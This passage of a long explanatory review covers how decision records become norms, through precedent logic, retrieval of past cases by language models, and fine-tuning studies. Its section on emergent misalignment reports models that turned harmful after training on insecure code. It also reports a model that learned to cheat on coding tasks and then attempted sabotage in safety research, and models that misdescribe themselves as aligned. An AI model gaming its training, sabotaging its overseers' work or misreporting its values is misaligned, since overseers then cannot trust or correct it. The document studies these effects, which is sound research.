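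Di Florio and colleagues illustrate the rule with a simplified version of the English civil courts. The Court of Appeal decides one case for the plaintiff, contrary to an earlier Supreme Court ruling, and later decides another for the defendant. The High Court then faces a case to which both Court of Appeal decisions apply. It can't disregard the first decision, even though it was a mistake, because the Court of Appeal ranks above it. But the decision for the defendant is more recent, so the High Court follows that one.

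Di Florio and colleagues prove that this rule gives exactly one outcome if there is at least one binding precedent and courts issued the relevant decisions one after another. If two courts issued conflicting decisions on the same day, or so close together that neither could have read the other's reasons, the rule may leave both outcomes open.

Their later paper, *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025), deals with longer chains of decisions. A ruling that overrules a precedent may itself be *per incuriam*, in which case the old precedent regains its force. And a court that departs from a precedent hasn't made a mistake if another court had already validly overruled it. A program therefore has to trace each precedent back through the decisions it depends on. The logical framework is meant for checking whether a machine-learning classifier's predictions respect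 precedent, but it is not yet a working checker.

If the fee office had an appeals board whose rulings bound the committee, one ruling that hardship outweighs earlier lateness would settle the question, whatever the committee had done in the 20 split cases. A model trained by behaviour cloning would treat that ruling as one more example. If there were no board and the committee were bound by its own rulings, the first of the 20 would be binding. Any later ruling that contradicted it without overruling it would be *per incuriam*, so the committee could disregard it. A later ruling would prevail only if the committee had the power to overrule itself and had used it. Di Florio and colleagues justify following the latest decision on the grounds that political, economic or social changes may affect how a court sees a precedent. That reason applies when a committee has deliberately changed its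 mind, but if its rulings merely vary from day to day, the first is no better a guide than the last.

### Who names the factors

Turning decisions into principles and precedents lets people inspect what a record commits them to. An applicant who loses because of a precedent can find it and argue that the new case is different. Committee members can also see what a ruling will require of them before they make it. Neither is possible when the office has only a model's estimate that the applicant has a 38 percent chance of success.

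The drawback is that somebody has to name the relevant factors, decide which side each one favours and find out the reason for each ruling. For the fee file, the office would have to go back to the committee. The file lists nothing against the four applicants in hardship whom the committee refused despite their clean records, so nobody could state a reason for those refusals from the file. A missing factor can also make a careful committee look inconsistent. If the ten granted requests in the split group all mentioned a recent illness, the rulings may not conflict.

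Even a complete list of factors may be too rigid, because the reason model assumes that a factor always favours the same side. Earlier lateness normally counts against an applicant, but it might count in the applicant's favour if it began with the illness that caused the hardship. Alcaraz and colleagues partly allow for this by letting other facts cancel, weaken or strengthen a reason. They estimate the weight of each reason from cases with known answers, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the guesses that fit best. Their method is more flexible, but the office would again have to defend estimated weights instead of pointing to a ruling.

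A language model could read the applicants' letters and propose factors that the clerks left out, though Clifford and colleagues' results suggest that different models would disagree about when a factor applies. Committee members would have to check the proposed factors, which would take an afternoon for the 20 split requests. They could give the reasons for their decisions at the same time, if they still remember them.

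## Language models that decide new cases from retrieved past ones

A language model can also compare applicants' letters directly, without anyone naming the factors first. When a new request arrives, a program looks up the most similar old requests, and the model uses them to decide the new one. The record is stored outside the model, so the model doesn't need retraining when the record changes. If the fee committee corrects an old ruling in the morning, the corrected version can guide decisions that afternoon.

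Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, divide the procedure into three steps. The first is retrieval. A separate model turns each letter into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program does the same with the new letter and retrieves the *k* old letters whose lists are closest to it. The usual measure of closeness between two lists *a* and *b* is

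similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. In the second step, a person or a language model checks each retrieved case and marks it either as a precedent or as inapplicable because of some important difference. The third step derives the decision from the cases that remain.

In the third step, either a program computes the decision from the precedents' labels, which makes the precedents binding, or the person or model reads the precedents as advice and then decides freely. The two methods often produce different results.

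Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, use a binding version for content moderation. They skip the second step and let the retrieved cases vote. Each case has its own similarity threshold and votes for its label only if the new post is at least that similar. Suppose a new letter to the fee office retrieves four old ones:

| Old ruling (invented data) | Similarity to the new letter | Threshold | Vote |
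|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | 0.91 | 0.80 | Grant |
| Refused | 0.88 | 0.90 | None |
| Refused | 0.84 | 0.80 | Refuse |
| Granted | 0.82 | 0.75 | Grant |

The applicant gets the waiver by two votes to one. If no case reached its threshold, the request would go to a person.

### Changing the record instead of the model

Lu and colleagues at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, tested the method on 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women. Twenty moderators had sorted the posts into four levels of risk. The library of precedents held 40,000 of these posts, and each new post could receive up to 16 votes. The researchers then introduced a new policy with several exemptions, which changed the labels of 10,000 posts.

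After the change, they updated the labels in the library but did not retrain the models. Average precision, the share of posts given a label that deserved it, fell from 84.6 to 82.9 percent. A fine-tuned language model fell from 77.2 to 65.1 percent, apparently because it had not been retrained on the revised labels. The test therefore shows how much precision drops when a trained model is left out of date, and retraining might have prevented the drop. A fine-tuned classifier that also retrieved examples from an editable library offers a more telling comparison. It fell slightly further, from 79.5 to 66.0 percent, which suggests that its training on the old labels influenced its decisions more than the examples it retrieved.

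Updating the record is still a lot of work when a policy changes. If the revised labels were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the library's posts needed new labels, and somebody had to choose them.

For the retrieval step, Lu and colleagues also trained a model on 100,000 annotated posts to pick out risky phrases, the main claim and the topic. They embedded this summary instead of the post. On a balanced set of 2,000 posts, precision for safe posts was 85.6 percent with the summaries and 66.0 percent with the raw text. The measure of similarity therefore depends on a judgment about what matters in a post. Sunstein said analogy needs an outside standard of relevance, and here the people who designed and annotated the summaries supplied it.

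Lu and colleagues advise keeping the labels in a library balanced, because a label can win votes simply because it is common. This makes sense if the imbalance comes from how staff collected the cases, but it can distort a record whose imbalance reflects what the deciders wanted. The fee file has 58 grants and 42 refusals, and the committee split evenly on applicants with both hardship and earlier lateness. Deleting 16 grants at random would balance the file, but would leave about 7 grants against 10 refusals among those applicants, so a vote would usually go against them.

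They also advise against storing many nearly identical cases, since these tend to share the same labelling mistakes and can outvote all the others. The panels that copied one another had the same problem, except that here each copy counts as a separate vote.

### Past cases against written rules

Chen and Zhang compared precedents with written rules in two tasks. In one, participants decided whether moderators should keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities, and the right answer was what the community's moderators had done. In the other, participants rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, and the right answer was the average rating from people with similar experiences of toxic content. The researchers recruited 35 members of the Reddit communities and 60 online workers whose experiences matched those of the original raters.

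Some participants saw the community's published rules or the rating guidelines. Others saw 15 similar past cases and marked which ones applied, and the program took the decision from those. These participants also gave their own decision, which didn't have to follow the precedents they had marked. GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, did the same tasks, but only with binding precedents, because 15 cases wouldn't fit in one prompt. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each approach was than written rules.

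| Group whose decisions were the standard | People, binding precedents | People, free to depart from precedents | GPT-4 Turbo, binding precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/Games | +16.0 | No significant gain | +32.9 |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 | No significant gain | +23.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | No significant gain | +20.0 | No significant gain |
| Raters who often see toxic posts but haven't been targets | +16.7 | No significant gain | +23.6 |
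| Raters who often see toxic posts and have been targets | +19.1 | No significant gain | +20.8 |

In four of the five groups, reading the precedents didn't help people much unless the precedents also determined the outcome. One likely reason is that the participants weren't the moderators. Community members may disagree with how their moderators behave, and binding precedents made participants reproduce decisions they might not have made themselves. This is useful if the aim is to apply the moderators' norms consistently, but it also repeats any mistakes the moderators made.

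r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was at fault, reversed the pattern. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators tolerate ambiguous comments, so there was less for precedents to clarify. That might explain why binding precedents helped little, but not why people did better when they were free to depart from them. The samples were also small. Participants judged batches of ten comments, and the results for people came from three batches for r/AmItheAsshole, two for r/Games and only one for r/Coronavirus.

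Accuracy levelled off at about three retrieved cases for one group of raters and five for r/Coronavirus, but was still rising at ten for r/Games. When very few cases were retrieved, sometimes none had the right outcome, so even a perfect choice among them would have led to the wrong decision.

Chen and Zhang gave people and models either rules or precedents. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested the effect of adding five precedents to the full list of rules. They used Jev and Laya, models that read ordinary text but return a choice and a probability instead of a written answer. The models had to identify which rule a post broke, if any. With precedents, Jev's accuracy rose from 52.7 to 65.1 percent in six large Reddit communities, from 48.4 to 53.6 percent in a test across many communities, and from 29.4 to 51.6 percent on Facebook's 41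 hate speech policies. Laya's accuracy changed by less than two points on the two Reddit tests and rose nine points on the Facebook policies, to only 15.5 percent.

These scores are less impressive than the gains. Half the comments in the Reddit tests broke no rule, so a moderator who never removed anything would score 50 percent. Given the precedents without the rules, Jev scored 58.3 percent in the wider test, mainly by clearing most comments. It caught only about a quarter of the violations.

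In another version of the Facebook test, Mazzoni and Failla removed the rules and replaced the policy names in the precedents with arbitrary codes. Jev did slightly better with the codes than with the names (52.5 against 50.9 percent). It could apparently assign a post the same code as similar posts without relying on what the code meant, much as a nearest-neighbour vote would.

Some evidence also suggests that cases can replace part of a long rulebook. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, studied how language models decide whether a request is safe to answer. All three models they tested became less helpful with harmless requests when required to consult a long list of detailed rules. Short principles with example cases worked better, though the models were fairly weak by current standards.

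### What in a past case changes the decision

If a language model reads the precedents and decides new cases itself, the office needs to know which parts of them influence the model's decisions. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated the influence of a past case's label from that of its facts.

In one of their examples, an Airbnb guest wants a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. The policy covers amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in three of six attempts when it saw no past cases. The researchers then added three weaker claims from nearly identical stays, such as a complaint about a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side. DeepSeek refused the refund all six times when these claims were labeled as failed, and approved it all six times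 when they were labeled as successful.

The full test used 65 requests under nine policies, including Best Buy's policy and the US tax authority's rules for waiving penalties. The researchers chose requests that DeepSeek had sometimes approved and sometimes denied. For each request, they wrote near-copies whose facts clearly called for approval or denial, and showed DeepSeek three of them at a time as past cases. DeepSeek approved 51.5 percent of the requests when it saw no past cases, and the following shares when it did.

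| Labels on the three past cases | Past cases with weaker claims | Past cases with stronger claims |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 76.7% | 40.0% |
| None | 58.5% | 34.6% |
| Deny | 32.1% | 6.4% |

Changing the labels from deny to approve raised approvals by 44.6 points in the first column and 33.6 in the second, an average of 39.1. In the row without labels, approvals were 23.8 points lower when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial, the opposite of what a designer might expect.

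Some of this is sound reasoning if precedents bind. A claim should succeed if weaker ones have succeeded, and fail if stronger ones have failed. Horty's reason model formalizes this idea. DeepSeek approved requests most often in the first situation (76.7 percent) and least often in the second (6.4 percent). These situations fit the principle only roughly, because many of the near-copies also differed from the request on some other point of the policy.

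DeepSeek also drew inferences that precedent doesn't support. Denying a weak claim is no reason to deny a stronger one, yet labeling the weaker claims as denied cut its approval rate from 58.5 to 32.1 percent. The prompt told the model to apply the written criteria, so even its sound inferences gave the past rulings an authority that the instructions had not given them.

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of the facts. Comparison with stronger requests may expose what the new one lacks, or the stronger requests may raise the model's standard for approval. The results don't show which is right, but past cases can influence the model's decision even without their labels.

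The effect of the labels varied a lot between models. The next table gives the results in percentage points for two sets of near-copies. The second set changed only the facts that made the request a close call.

| Model | Effect of changing labels from deny to approve | Effect of replacing weaker with stronger past cases, no labels |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1; +51.9 | −23.8; not detected |
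| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2; +31.3 | −22.1; −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0; +23.1 | −27.2; −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not detected in either set | −19.0; −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3; +36.4 | −19.5; −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Not detected in either set | −12.8; −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Not detected; −7.9 | −27.2; −41.0 |

On average, the labels had no positive effect on Opus and Sol, the largest Claude and GPT models, and Sol's decisions shifted slightly against the labels in one set. An average near zero can hide changes in individual decisions. In the second set, approve labels raised Opus's approval rate for 11 requests and lowered it for 20.

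Warnings reduced the effect of the labels but did not eliminate it. Telling DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria take precedence lowered the effect from 39.0 to 21.8 points. Telling it not to rely on past decisions at all lowered the effect only to 29.1 points. In a separate test with invented policies, letting DeepSeek reason before answering lowered the effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points.

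Near-copies are rare in most offices, so the results for less similar cases may be more realistic. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the labels' effect on DeepSeek was 6.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. When a keyword search picked the three best matches from a record that contained no near-copies of the request, the effect was 25.1 points. Reversing every label in that record moved DeepSeek's decisions 15.6 points towards the wrong labels, compared with 24.9 points when near-copies of the request were available. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that if an office also stores the resulting decisions, the errors can spread to later ones.

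Even correctly labeled precedents made the strongest models agree less often with human judgments. Three people read the written policies and agreed on an answer for 39 of the requests. Sol matched those answers 94.9 percent of the time without past cases. When it was given retrieved cases with correct labels, its agreement fell by 15.4 points, and Opus's fell by 19.7. Reversing the labels then raised Opus's agreement by 12 points, which is hard to explain if it was using the labels as evidence of how to read the policy.

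These results have some limitations. The researchers wrote the requests and past cases with an AI assistant, and they chose requests that were hard for DeepSeek, which may not have been as hard for the other models. The three readers didn't know how any real refund desk applies its policy, and the policy didn't directly settle 35 of the 40 requests they considered. A model that disagreed with their consensus could therefore still have matched a real desk's practice.

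### Models given the judges' papers

Two experiments compared language models with professional judges who had decided the same invented cases. The researchers supplied the precedents, so the models didn't have to search for them. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o the materials from a study of 31 US federal judges. In the case, a general appealed his war crimes conviction for helping an army that had attacked civilians. The legal question was whether guilt required that his help was specifically directed at the crimes.

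Each judge received a precedent that supported either upholding the conviction or reversing it. The defendant either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. His later conduct was supposed to be legally irrelevant, but the judges were more likely to uphold the remorseless defendant's conviction. The precedent had no significant effect on their decisions.

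GPT-4o followed the precedent more often than the judges did and showed no significant response to sympathy. When the precedent supported convicting the sympathetic man, it upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only about 40 percent of the judges did. It resembled the 91 law students in a follow-up study. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for GPT-4o, so it worked from its own summaries, which put it at a disadvantage. But Gemini 3 Pro read the full documents and also decided more like the students than the judges.

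Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They asked it to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, and it answered 17 or 18 whatever the facts and the precedent. When they told it to take sympathy into account, it mentioned the man's good works and dismissed them. It could describe how judges with different philosophies might rule, but when told to decide as a *legal realist*, someone who thinks judges do and should look beyond formal rules, it still upheld the conviction and added policy reasons. Sympathy changed its responses under only one prompt, which asked it to assess the trial court as a legal scholar. It then agreed with the conviction more often when the man was sympathetic, the reverse of what the judges did.

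*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran 2026) describes a second experiment, about a car accident. A court had valued the injured passenger's pain and suffering and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. Both parties lived in one of these states when the accident happened in the other. A court in Wyoming had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota's courts instead apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experiment's designers took to be the one where both parties lived.

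GPT-5 reached the designers' answer in all 200 runs, while the 61 federal judges reached it 52 percent of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party.

The judges may not have been careless, however. The law required the cap in 46 percent of their cases, but they applied it in only 31 percent. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation. The shortfall was 17 percentage points under South Dakota's flexible standard and 8 points under Wyoming's fixed rule, which fits the idea that judges used whatever discretion they had. Posner and Saran also doubt that the South Dakota standard always pointed to the parties' home state, so some of the apparent errors may have been reasonable readings of the law. But Wyoming's rule was clear, so a judge who applied Wyoming law and avoided the cap after a Kansas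 accident either departed from the rule or misread the facts.

Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law in every run, GPT-4o did so in 90 percent of runs, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 did so in only 50 percent. GPT-4.1 was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming, apparently because it applied the law of the parties' home state everywhere. A model can thus appear to follow one rule perfectly without checking which rule applies.

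### Better judging or a failure to learn

Posner and Saran disagree with the many readers of the first experiment who concluded that the model was simply a better judge. They object that the same argument would imply that law students are better judges than professionals. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asks in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* They think human judges' willingness to depart from rules can prevent unjust results and maintain public confidence. They suggest that AI might handle minor disputes in which people agree that rules should apply mechanically, with human judges reviewing its decisions.

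The comparison with students is weaker than it looks, because students may lack judgment in many areas and still be right to ignore a war criminal's charm. Sympathy for a remorseful defendant is a much worse reason to depart from the law than concern for an accident victim who would lose two thirds of her damages. The first experiment gives little support to the idea that judges depart from rules wisely. The second gives more, though Kansans might object to federal judges quietly setting aside a limit their legislature enacted.

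The experiments have a more basic limitation for someone who wants a machine to learn values from past decisions, because they did not show the models how the judges had ruled. GPT-5 had the statutes, the precedents and both parties' arguments, but no record of judges avoiding damage caps, so it had little chance to learn that norm. A fairer test would give a model half the judges' rulings and ask it to predict the other half.

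Posner and Saran decided against fine-tuning GPT-4o on published opinions, partly because judges don't mention sympathy in them. But behaviour cloning could learn sympathy's influence from the outcomes, even if no judge admits to it. Whether a court should want a machine to copy that influence is a separate question. If judges leave their real reasons out of their opinions, a model that copies them faithfully will leave those reasons out too.

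Newer models may also be better at imitating particular judges than GPT-4o was. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) asks models to predict how a judge would resolve a disputed question from a profile of that judge's legal philosophy, and finds that the leading models have considerable potential. However, such a profile gives a model much more information than an instruction to be a realist.

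### Choosing between the record and the rules

Retrieved precedents made GPT-4 Turbo much more accurate in Chen and Zhang's study but made Opus and Sol less accurate in Yao and colleagues'. What each study counted as a right answer explains most of the difference. Chen and Zhang wanted the decision that particular moderators or raters had made. Past rulings are good evidence of those decisions, and a published rulebook leaves out much of what moderators do. Yao and colleagues wanted the answer that careful readers would give from the written policy alone, and past rulings can easily distract a model from that answer.

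The models also differ by about three years of progress. GPT-4 Turbo may have needed examples partly because it applied written rules badly, a weakness that Sol hardly seems to have. But even a stronger model can't work out an unwritten norm from a rulebook. Caputo calls the hope that rules can fully specify what to do "the dead dream of legal formalism". GPT-5's perfect score doesn't show that they can, because the experiment's designers chose a question to which they thought the law gave one answer.

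The third difference is who makes the final decision. In Chen and Zhang's procedure, the model only judged whether each precedent applied, and a program took the outcome from the labels. In Yao and colleagues' test, the model saw the labels and made the decision. An office that wants its precedents to be binding can't assume that a model like Opus or Sol will follow them just because they are in the prompt. Letting the model choose the applicable precedents and having a program derive the decision would be safer. Wrong labels would then affect the outcome directly, so the office would have to check them more carefully. None of these studies tested the newest models in that arrangement.

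The fee office could test in an afternoon whether its system follows the retrieved labels. It would run twenty close requests several times each with the labels as they stand, then again with the labels reversed. Most of the decisions should change if the committee means its old rulings to bind, and stay the same if only the written policy counts.

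## How the choice of training examples changes a model's norms

When the fee office keeps its rulings outside the model, it can reverse the labels and see which decisions change. Training a model on the rulings is harder to check, because it can also change how the model answers questions unrelated to late fees. Developers sometimes want this, since a small set of good examples might teach a norm that no list of cases could cover, but a narrow fault in the record can also change those unrelated answers.

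### Eighty texts and a thousand examples

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) tested how far a very small dataset could change OpenAI's GPT-3. They wrote down positions on eight sensitive topics. On human characteristics, for instance, the model should oppose unhealthy beauty standards and treat attractiveness as subjective. They then wrote 80 questions, and a professional writer answered each in 40 to 340 words. Only ten questions targeted topics on which the model had done badly. The other 70 covered broad subjects such as history, science and government policy, and one was why San Francisco doesn't build more housing.

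Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes on these texts. They also trained control models on 100 neutral snippets from books and Wikipedia to check whether any well-written text would have the same effect. Three people rated how well each answer matched the written positions, without knowing which model had produced it. The models trained on the 80 texts scored significantly better than both the original and the control models, and the largest models improved most. On most tests of general ability, the largest model's accuracy stayed within 1 percent of the original's.

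Of the 40 test questions, 34 resembled nothing in the training set, so the models weren't just repeating it. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that the training texts brought out attitudes GPT-3 had already learned from similar writing in pretraining. They acknowledge that, if so, the method would work less well for cultures that rarely appear in that writing.

The control was imperfect because its snippets were not answers to questions, so part of the improvement may have come from practice at answering in a measured tone. The raters also used the positions that had guided the writer, so the scores measure agreement with those positions, whether or not they are good. The training also had unintended effects. For example, the words the models most often used to describe women included "Independent" but also "Tomboy". *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) describes small targeted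 datasets as promising but notes that this one took a lot of paid human work, and that the result depends on the values of the people who write and evaluate the texts.

Two years later, in *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from question-and-answer sites, how-to articles and a writing forum, wrote 200 themselves, and took the last 50 from an existing collection. People then compared the model, also called LIMA, with other systems on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43 percent of the time, and generally preferred LIMA to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

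Zhou and colleagues proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while later training teaches it which style and format to use. In tests with a smaller model, the quality and variety of the training examples mattered more than their number. Removing the quality filters from one source lowered the average helpfulness score by half a point on a six-point scale.

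The hypothesis fits style better than it fits norms. LIMA's training set included 13 examples in which the assistant rejects all or part of a harmful request and explains why. The trained model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. The 13 examples taught the model something about refusing, but not enough to make it refuse reliably. Examples can also change norms unintentionally. Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary instruction datasets shifted models' stances on immigration.

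### When a narrow fault spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that such unintended effects can extend well beyond the training task. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that they fine-tuned GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and other models on answers to programming requests in which the code had security holes. The trained models wrote insecure code, but also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

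Betley and colleagues ran two controls. Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, so fine-tuning on code wasn't the cause. Training on insecure code presented as educational didn't produce it either. The second result is more informative because the code was still insecure and only its apparent purpose had changed.

One explanation is that training makes a model more like the kind of writer who would produce the examples. Suppose the odds that this writer is hostile rather than helpful start at 1 to 99, and that a hostile writer is twice as likely to supply insecure code. Ten examples of insecure code multiply the odds by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, which makes a hostile writer about ten times as likely as a helpful one. If every request says that the code is for teaching, both writers are about equally likely to supply it, and the odds stay at 1 to 99.

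Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the results in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) are consistent with it. The researchers found that a general tendency towards misalignment achieved a lower training loss than a narrow one and held up better when they disturbed the model. A model could learn the narrow fault alone only when they added a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

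A model trained on a record of decisions may learn what sort of person makes such decisions, as well as the decisions themselves. If clerks had routinely refused waivers to people who complained about the office, a model trained on their decisions might learn to refuse complainers, and might also become vindictive in other tasks. This is an extrapolation, since these experiments used sets of deliberately bad answers. Four odd refusals among 100 ordinary rulings should do much less damage. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026) reports that mixing in other data suppresses emergent misalignment on standard tests.

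Other researchers have reproduced the effect under different conditions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports it in reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, so it isn't limited to fine-tuning on examples. Training on bad medical advice also causes it, and so, more surprisingly, does training on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The AI researcher Owain Evans told 80,000 Hours about a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training at Anthropic. When Anthropic then used it to help with safety research in a real codebase, it attempted sabotage.

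### Villains or neighbours

Researchers disagree about why the fault spreads. Wang and colleagues attribute it to features inside the model that represent misaligned characters, or *personas*. On this account, the model learns these features from the many villains in its pretraining text, and later training on bad examples strengthens them.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looked for the origin of persona features in four open models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. When the researchers strengthened single features in well-behaved models, up to 62 percent of the answers became misaligned. Adjusting features in misaligned models brought the rate almost back to normal. The researchers then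 searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think that talk of personas makes an ordinary kind of generalization look mysterious. They recorded a model's internal activations before fine-tuning, averaged them over the prompts in a bad dataset, and measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from that average. GPT-5.4 then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for evil from 0 to 100. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get answers with higher evil scores. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evil score averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

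That figure probably overstates the relationship somewhat. Li and colleagues report the correlation from the layer of each model where it was strongest, though they found the pattern in many layers. In all of their four datasets except the insecure code, the closest prompts were also the most open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. GPT-5.4's scores also agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.60).

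Their other results are harder to explain by a single villainous character. Rewriting the training examples from advice to code, or the reverse, while keeping their content the same reduced the effect by about half on average. Instructing a model to play an evil character made its answers worse by an amount unrelated to distance. Li and colleagues also extracted the direction in a model's activations that separated misaligned answers from harmless ones. Bad medical and bad financial advice gave similar directions, but the direction for insecure code was unrelated to the medical one. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

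These findings count against the idea that every bad dataset activates the same persona. They don't rule out a role for personas, and Vetter and colleagues' steering results would be hard to explain without one. Fine-tuning may strengthen several villainous features, mostly for prompts like those in the training data. The distance result is more useful to the fee office because it suggests where to look for problems first. A model trained on a harsh fee file is most likely to be harsh about nearby matters, such as requests to defer rent or cancel a parking fine.

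Asking the model about its own values wouldn't be a reliable way to learn how training changed them. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a model on six kinds of bad example, including insecure code and risky financial advice. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, but others identified themselves as aligned despite behaving harmfully.

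### Stated purposes and reasons

The educational version of the insecure code suggests that an explanation attached to an example can limit what else a model learns from it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a second experiment that suggests the same. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic saw emergent misalignment in a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its training tasks. They eliminated the misalignment by training the model further on documents, written like ordinary pretraining text, that broke the association between such cheating and bad behaviour in general.

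Developers can also place the explanation in the prompt. In *inoculation prompting*, they write a training prompt that requests the unwanted behaviour, so that the model is less likely to produce it unasked. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* lists this among the methods that suppress emergent misalignment on standard tests, along with further training on helpful, honest and harmless answers. But passing such tests may be weak evidence that a model is aligned. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that ordinary alignment training made their model behave safely in chat but left it misaligned in tasks where it acted as an agent.

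A fee committee could apply the idea by recording its reasons. "Refused because this month's waiver budget was spent" is probably less likely to make a model harsh than a bare refusal to someone in hardship, but none of these experiments compared the same rulings with and without the deciders' reasons. False reasons might do harm, since a file of spiteful refusals, each with a polite excuse, could teach a model to be spiteful and to hide it.

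An experiment could settle much of the question of whether rulings should include reasons, and *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) offers a suitable design. It uses 24 datasets in 12 matched pairs, with 4,100 training examples in each. Both datasets in a pair contain the same prompts, but one has aligned answers and the other has misaligned ones, so any difference between the trained models must come from the answers. A developer could build pairs that differ only in whether the rulings include reasons, train a model on each dataset, and test which model does better on cases unlike those in the training data.

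Bad training examples can worsen a model's behaviour beyond the topics they cover. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of the same interview with Evans, good examples may improve it in the same way, an effect called "emergent alignment". The PALMS results look like an early instance, since most of the 80 texts had little to do with the topics on which the models improved. But the writer and editors made all 80 texts consistent with the same positions. Few committees are that consistent, so records of their decisions may have a weaker effect.

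### Models that stop in 1930

Fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on a very large amount of text. Developers can also curate that text, most simply by leaving out everything after a certain date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. American case law up to that date includes *Buck v. Bell*, but not the later rulings and scholarship that treat forced sterilization as a wrong.

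Ranke-4B is a family of similar models whose training data ends in different years, from 1913 to 1946. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth built the models to study how people reasoned before they knew what would happen next (*History LLMs*). A prompt can't remove a modern model's knowledge of the Second World War. Because the Ranke-4B models have different cut-off years, researchers can in principle ask each one the same moral question and see when the answer changes. Göttlich and colleagues say that such models reproduce the norms of their period more reliably than prompted modern ones, but they don't give measurements.

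Even the cut-off is hard to enforce. Talkie knows some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations because the filter missed some later text. Levine and colleagues also trained Talkie with DPO on the preferences of a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make it better at conversation, and they concede that this influenced its behaviour. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to avoid this modern influence by using 1,000 examples inspired by LIMA. The answers contain only words from the historical passages they are based on, plus a short list of function words.

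Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, measured some of Talkie's moral attitudes. They turned old survey questions into unfinished sentences and had the model complete each with a verdict and a reason. One sentence was about a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support the household. They sampled each answer 25 times and generally used the most common verdict. On 10 of 12 topics, Talkie's verdict was the opposite of GPT-5.5's. For example, its answer described interracial marriage as "unsuccessful" on the grounds that racial differences harm harmony in marriage.

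Ten out of 12 is a large difference, but the researchers had picked contested topics, some of them because surveys showed big changes in opinion. GPT-5.5 differs from Talkie in size and training as well as date, and it often declined to take a side until the researchers forced it to choose. Comparing Talkie with its "modern twin" would be fairer, because Levine and colleagues built that model with the same architecture and amount of computation but trained it on web text.

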